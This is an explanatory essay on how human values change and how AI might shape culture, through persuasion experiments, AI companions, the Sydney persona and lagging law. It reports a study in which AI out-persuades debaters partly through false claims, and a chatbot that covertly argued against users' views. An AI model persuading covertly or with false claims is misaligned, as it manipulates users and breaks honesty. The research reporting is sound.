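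Four years is a short time in a life, however. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six longer-running surveys to argue that adults do keep changing. He found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that people moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) In their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries, change during the surveys accounted for an average of less than 10% of the stable differences between people. The researchers disagree more about how to describe adults than about how much adults change.

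### Waiting for a new generation

If most adults keep their views, a society's values change mainly as older people die and younger ones grow up. Suppose new adults replace 1.5% of the adult population each year, and 80% of them accept some practice that only 30% of the people they replace accepted. National support then rises by

0.015 × (80 − 30) = 0.75 percentage points a year

and a gain of 20 points takes about 27 years. Even if every new adult accepted the practice and everyone who died had rejected it, support could rise by only 1.5 points a year.

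American support for same-sex marriage rose faster than that. In Gallup's polls it went from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, or about 1.7 points a year. Generational replacement could have accounted for at most 28.5 of those 33 points, and in practice far fewer, so many adults must have changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change in interviewees' answers to all six of their questions on gay rights. They think the issue was so prominent that more people than usual were open to revising their views.

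The rise in support for legalizing marijuana has been attributed mostly to new generations, but that explanation seems incomplete. Gallup found that support rose from 36% in 2005 to 51% in 2014, slightly more than generational replacement could achieve even if every new adult supported legalization and everyone who died had opposed it.

Support for same-sex marriage, one of the fastest changes in values that pollsters have recorded, grew at a rate of about five percentage points every three years. AI 2027 goes from weak AI agents to superintelligence in about three years, so its politicians and generals would be making new kinds of decisions with mostly old values. Plan A allows ten more years, enough for new adults to make up about 15% of the adult population. Only Hanson's copied minds, whose generations pass in days, could change their values much faster than this.

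These figures describe how people change in a culture made by other people, so they are a weaker guide to change in a culture where AI does much of the writing, choosing and talking.

### When AI makes and selects culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Recipes, songs, religions and political ideas compete for people's attention, and the ones people copy survive. Some spread because they help their followers, and others because they exploit human weaknesses or force people to take part. All of them have needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited the harm they could do, because an idea that ruins its followers eventually has none left. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful now.

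Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still decided what to print and film. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to create, choose and pass on culture as well. An idea could then survive without human followers, and the most successful ideas might be those that are easy for AI systems to understand and repeat. An ideology that was terrible for people could last much longer if AIs kept promoting it.

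An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because language models could imitate it so easily, though nobody had designed it to spread.

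AI could make culture evolve faster. Websites already show different headlines to different visitors and keep the one that gets the most clicks. With enough computing power, AI could do the same with conspiracy theories or moral doctrines and find the most compelling version of each. People have slowly learned to be wary of spam and social media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned wariness "cultural antibodies" and worry that new hazards will arrive faster than people can learn to recognize them.

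The argument rests on a real dependence that AI could remove, but there is little evidence for the argument so far. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to keep such characters from appearing. As long as companies earn money from human customers, they also have a reason to select material people want, though this includes material people later regret consuming. The argument is much stronger if AIs mostly write for other AIs, because hardly anyone would notice what was spreading.

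AI has already had a small effect on how people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied about 280,000 videos from academic YouTube channels. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some of the words common in its output, such as "delve" and "meticulous", up to about 50% more often than before. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, so researchers at Florida State University looked at unscripted podcasts. In 2025 they also reported increases in many such words. That is fast for a change in speech, but people can pick up new words quickly without changing their beliefs.

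### How well AI persuades

Persuasion experiments come closer to testing beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

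| Persuader | Average shift toward the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had a good opportunity to win. They included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. Before their second attempt, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

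The AI beat the coached debaters mostly by writing more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

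The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Most people evidently drifted back toward their old views, as Kiley and Vaisey's work would suggest. The AI's remaining effect is nevertheless notable for a single conversation.

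### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three treatments for eight weeks:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up
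- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot probably had less effect because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot unless asked to. The authors conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy.

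Campaigns had the same difficulty in the 2026 midterms. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one that sent AI-written text messages to voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. At that rate, a campaign that contacts 100,000 voters gets 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation that worked as well as the open one in the experiment, about 360 people would change sides. If the effect then faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 50 would still be on the new side months later.

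Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and voters can't ask an advertisement questions.

The cost of reaching people also limits what AI can do, because a campaign still has to pay to deliver messages that AI writes for almost nothing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

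People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. In a British experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues tested. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to help, so disclosing the intent to persuade seems to matter more than disclosing that AI wrote the message. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Both defenses work within minutes, but someone has to know about the manipulation first.

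### AI as a companion

An AI companion doesn't have to compete for attention, because its user comes back to talk. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to spread because people want more patience and affection than other people have time to give. As more social life passes through AI, avoiding AI also becomes harder. They compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

They think human culture could flourish in such a world and still lose influence. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Similarly, people could have better songs and stories than ever while AI systems decided most of what the wider culture valued. In the extreme case, culture would develop too quickly for people to understand it.

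So far, AI companionship is roughly on the schedule of AI 2027. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 27% of American adult internet users had used AI for a social or emotional purpose in the past six months. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of adult internet users. The AI 2027 forecast is 10%, for a date more than a year after the survey, but it counts only "close" friends. The survey also defined companionship broadly, including the use of AI for amusement.

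The share was about the same among people under 30 (36%) and people aged 30 to 49 (38%), but lower among people 65 or older (14%). It may be higher among teenagers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly.

Most of these attachments still look fairly light. Among the adults who used AI this way, 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, while 36% would not miss it at all. Only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family, while 59% prefer people. But 39% had told it things they would not tell anyone else, and 11% had used it to explore whom or what to vote for.

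The effect of AI companions on people's other relationships is hard to establish. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and spent less time with others by the end, even after accounting for their loneliness and time with others at the start. But the participants chose how much to use it, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

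### Whether small effects add up

A shift of 1 point in eight weeks may matter, because adults change so little. The covert chatbot moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, about half as far as the adults in Lersch's study moved in ten years. If the effect lasted and each further eight weeks added as much, a year of such conversations would move opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts or that it accumulates. The open conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues lost about 85% of their effect within months, and later weeks may add less if the people easiest to persuade change their minds first.

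Persuasion also accumulates only if it keeps pushing people in the same direction. When two opposing parties use equally good AI, much of the effect should cancel out, as it does with advertising. Much less would cancel out if hundreds of millions of people took advice from a few models with the same leanings. A company could create such a leaning on purpose, or training could create one by accident. Even then, users would have to raise the subject often enough for the leaning to matter.

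A change in values also differs from a change of opinion on one policy. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that lasting change is most likely among the young and where daily habits support it. A teenager who confides in an AI every evening meets both conditions, unlike an adult who discusses British policy with a stranger for 14 minutes. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a sudden change in adults' values, but they hardly test the slower change that Kulveit and colleagues fear. To test that, researchers would have to follow young users for years, during which the models would change many times.

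### Laws that lag and laws that lead

Law and custom can lag behind behavior for a long time. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the law only in 2024, long after most people had stopped expecting the police to enforce it. American support for legal marijuana passed 50% in 2013, but recreational use was still illegal under federal law 12 years later.

Laws can also change before public opinion does. The Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, but in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported such a ban, according to Kiley and Vaisey. When Alabama removed its unenforceable ban from its constitution in 2000, about 40% of voters wanted to keep it. So a government could give AI systems rights, or forbid people to marry them, decades before most people agreed.

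Lawmakers have been fairly quick to regulate AI companions. A California law took effect in January 2026, about three years after ChatGPT made conversations with chatbots common. It requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if they might reasonably mistake it for a person. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law does not require companies to disclose that a chatbot is trying to persuade users.

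Privacy law has changed more slowly. In July 2025, Altman acknowledged that conversations with ChatGPT lacked the legal protection of conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and that a court could order OpenAI to hand them over. The lack of such protection can hurt someone the first time a court requests their AI conversations, whereas an old adultery law does little harm when nobody enforces it.
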